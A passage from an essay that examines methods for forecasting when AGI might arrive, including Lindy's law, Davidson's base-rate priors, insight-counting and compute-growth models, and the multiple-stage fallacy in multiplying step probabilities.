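The formula also has a long tail, which is less helpful to Alexander. It gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized change takes more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. He points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take about three to five years. But that is their central estimate, and he is comparing it with the early end of his own range. His central estimates are nine and sixteen years.

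The estimated wait also depends on which milestones count. If the last landmark on Alexander's list, the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, was as large as the change we need, the median wait is two years. If nothing since backpropagation caught on in 1986 was large enough, it is 40 years. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* argued in January 2026 that the transformer was the only major innovation of the past decade, so a groundbreaking design was unlikely. But even if major innovations arrive at random and average only one per decade, the chance of another within three years is 26%, almost exactly the figure Alexander reached.

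Alexander thinks Lindy's law overstates the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing extremely fast. He accepts that later discoveries may be harder, but says fields usually attract enough new researchers to keep the time between discoveries about the same. This is in tension with his view that companies won't pursue new paradigms while scaling still works, which would mean that many of the new researchers aren't looking for new paradigms.

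Alexander expects that to change quickly if scaling stops working. There would be a few months of confusion while companies tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume. That requires one of those proposals to work, but after the perceptron the field waited well over a decade for a good way to train networks with more layers. Alexander is more convincing about what would happen after the discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could use the computing power they have now.

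His calculation gives a date for the next paradigm, which is also a date for AGI only if AGI needs no other paradigm. If AGI requires two independent advances as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once, the chance of finding both within three years is one in sixteen. If work on the second can't begin until the first is found, Lindy's law doesn't give a useful estimate, because the elapsed time it relies on restarts at zero. A day after the first discovery, the formula would predict the second almost immediately.

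Alexander wanted to show that the need for a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI as a distant concern. His argument requires only a substantial chance that AGI will arrive early. Even a one-in-sixteen chance is hard to ignore if AGI could be as dangerous as he fears.

### Base rates and counts of insights

Tom Davidson used a similar calculation in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* explains that the model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

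In the simplest version, the forecaster chooses a chance for the first year, 1/*m*. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *t* years is

*t* / (*t* + *n* + *m* − 1).

This is Alexander's formula with *m* − 1 imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. Laplace's rule, which gave 20% after three failed proposals, sets *m* at 2. AI research started in 1956, so there had been 65 years of failure by the end of 2020, and Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But it also gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 1956, which is absurd. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the figure for 2036 falls to 4%. Davidson tried a range of starting values and also counted trials in researcher-years and computing power, since AI research got far more of both in 2020 than in 1960.

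Another model counts insights. It starts with a guess at the fraction of necessary insights people already have and assumes the rest will arrive at a steady rate. To find the rate, its designers listed discoveries since 1945 that they judged at least as important as the LSTM, a 1997 network design for handling sequences such as text.

Epoch AI compared these models with Cotra's "biological anchors", which uses the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power AGI needs. Epoch's staff also weighted each model by how much they trusted it. The weights add up to 1 across all five models, three of which are shown here.

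| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Davidson's base rates | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Counting insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |

The insight model seems the closest to the debate about missing ingredients, but Epoch's staff hardly trusted it. Its low probability of AGI comes largely from the initial guess about what fraction of the needed insights had already been found. If every fraction from zero to one were equally likely, a steady rate of discovery since 1945 would imply a chance of about 50% by 2100, by the same reasoning as Lindy's law. The model gives 15%. We can't tell from the history of insights which guess is better, because it doesn't show how many are needed in total.

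All three forecasts date from 2022 or earlier. Davidson meant his as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence, and the systems built since then have provided a great deal of it. Using his figures unchanged would mean ignoring that evidence, including the proofs and programs of 2026.

### Fast-growing inputs

We can also measure progress by research effort instead of years. One participant in *Forecasting Thread*, an online discussion of AI timelines, described the idea that there is a 50% chance we are at least halfway through the researcher-years AGI requires. Most AI research is recent, so this makes the estimated wait much shorter. If effort had always grown by 20% a year, the total would double every 3.8 years, which would also be the median wait. Very long waits would become much less likely, with only a 10% chance of waiting more than 13 years.

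The same participant doubted that the rule made sense. It would apply equally to a rat's brain, a copy of a human brain and a vastly superhuman AI, so we would be halfway to all of them at once.

Carl Shulman argued that the computing power used for machine learning had been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of AI's history. Developers were therefore moving through the possible requirements for AGI much faster, so the chance of reaching the right amount in any one year was unusually high. For example, suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten factors of ten. If computing power grows tenfold every two years, the chance of AGI is 5% a year. At a quarter of that rate, it is 1.25%.

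The chance would fall again if growth slowed, which Ord thinks may happen. Some of the early growth came from companies spending more money and switching existing chip production to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely.

Forecasts based on computing power also have a mixed record. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed his prediction to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg said in about 2000 that it would come in the late 2020s, which may turn out to be close. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2050.

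Benson-Tilsen accepts Shulman's reasoning if every necessary input is growing this fast, but he thinks insight is growing more slowly. Many of the new researchers think alike, he says, and work on enlarging or varying existing systems. Adding people also does little to speed up ideas that must come in sequence. Suppose AGI needs enough computing power and one new idea, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving within ten years. The chance of both arriving is 25%. Unlimited computing power would raise that only to 50%.

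But the inputs may not be independent. One commenter on his post had several projects on hold because LLMs would have to be between a hundred and a million times faster to make them practical. The commenter said the cost of running LLMs was falling tenfold each year, so they found it hard to believe in a wait of 20 or 50 years. Another pointed out that people with new parts to play with can discover things by tinkering, even if they don't understand the parts well. Once they have tried the obvious combinations, they need more new parts or more understanding. This commenter suggested lowering the chance of AGI soon if a year or two passed without a significant breakthrough, or if scaling stopped producing new abilities. People can check both conditions, and neither has clearly been met.

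### Multiplying too many steps

Adding enough steps to a forecast can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that it can be persuasive because people tend to find middling probabilities reasonable, and multiplying many of them always gives a small number. Eight steps at 75% each give a combined probability of 10%. If each step should have been 95%, the answer should have been 66%.

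Yudkowsky's example was an August 2015 forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and got a total of about 2%. But if Trump had survived the first five, he would evidently have been a stronger candidate than Silver thought, and his chance at the sixth would have been much higher than 50%. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded.

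The same mistake can affect the table of missing ingredients. Suppose we think AI research is equally likely to be easy, with each ingredient taking two years on average, or hard, with each taking twenty. The chance of finding any one ingredient within five years is then 57%, and cubing that to get the chance of finding all three gives 18%. But the three searches will tend to succeed or fail together. The chance of finding all three is 77% if research is easy and 1% if it is hard, so the correct answer is 39%, more than twice as high.

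*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a long series of steps, including a 60% chance that researchers develop the necessary algorithms in time. For the total to fall below 1%, the other steps must have a combined probability of less than 1.7%. A critic objected that the 60% already seemed to allow for the many ways complicated projects go wrong, yet later steps reduced the total again because the algorithms might be too slow. If so, the forecast counts some of the same difficulties twice. A list of steps can also treat something as necessary when there is a way round it, as there was for arithmetic.

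Refusing to multiply the probabilities is risky too. The website Farnam Street quotes a 1974 passage in which Kahneman cites earlier studies showing that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. People start from the chance of a single step and don't lower it enough. Someone who thinks each ingredient will probably arrive within five years can easily conclude that all of them probably will.

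Optimists can also make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to AGI and overestimating each one's chance of success a little. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance of each is 2%, the total is only 18%. And if all ten depend on the same undiscovered learning method, ten routes are little better than one.
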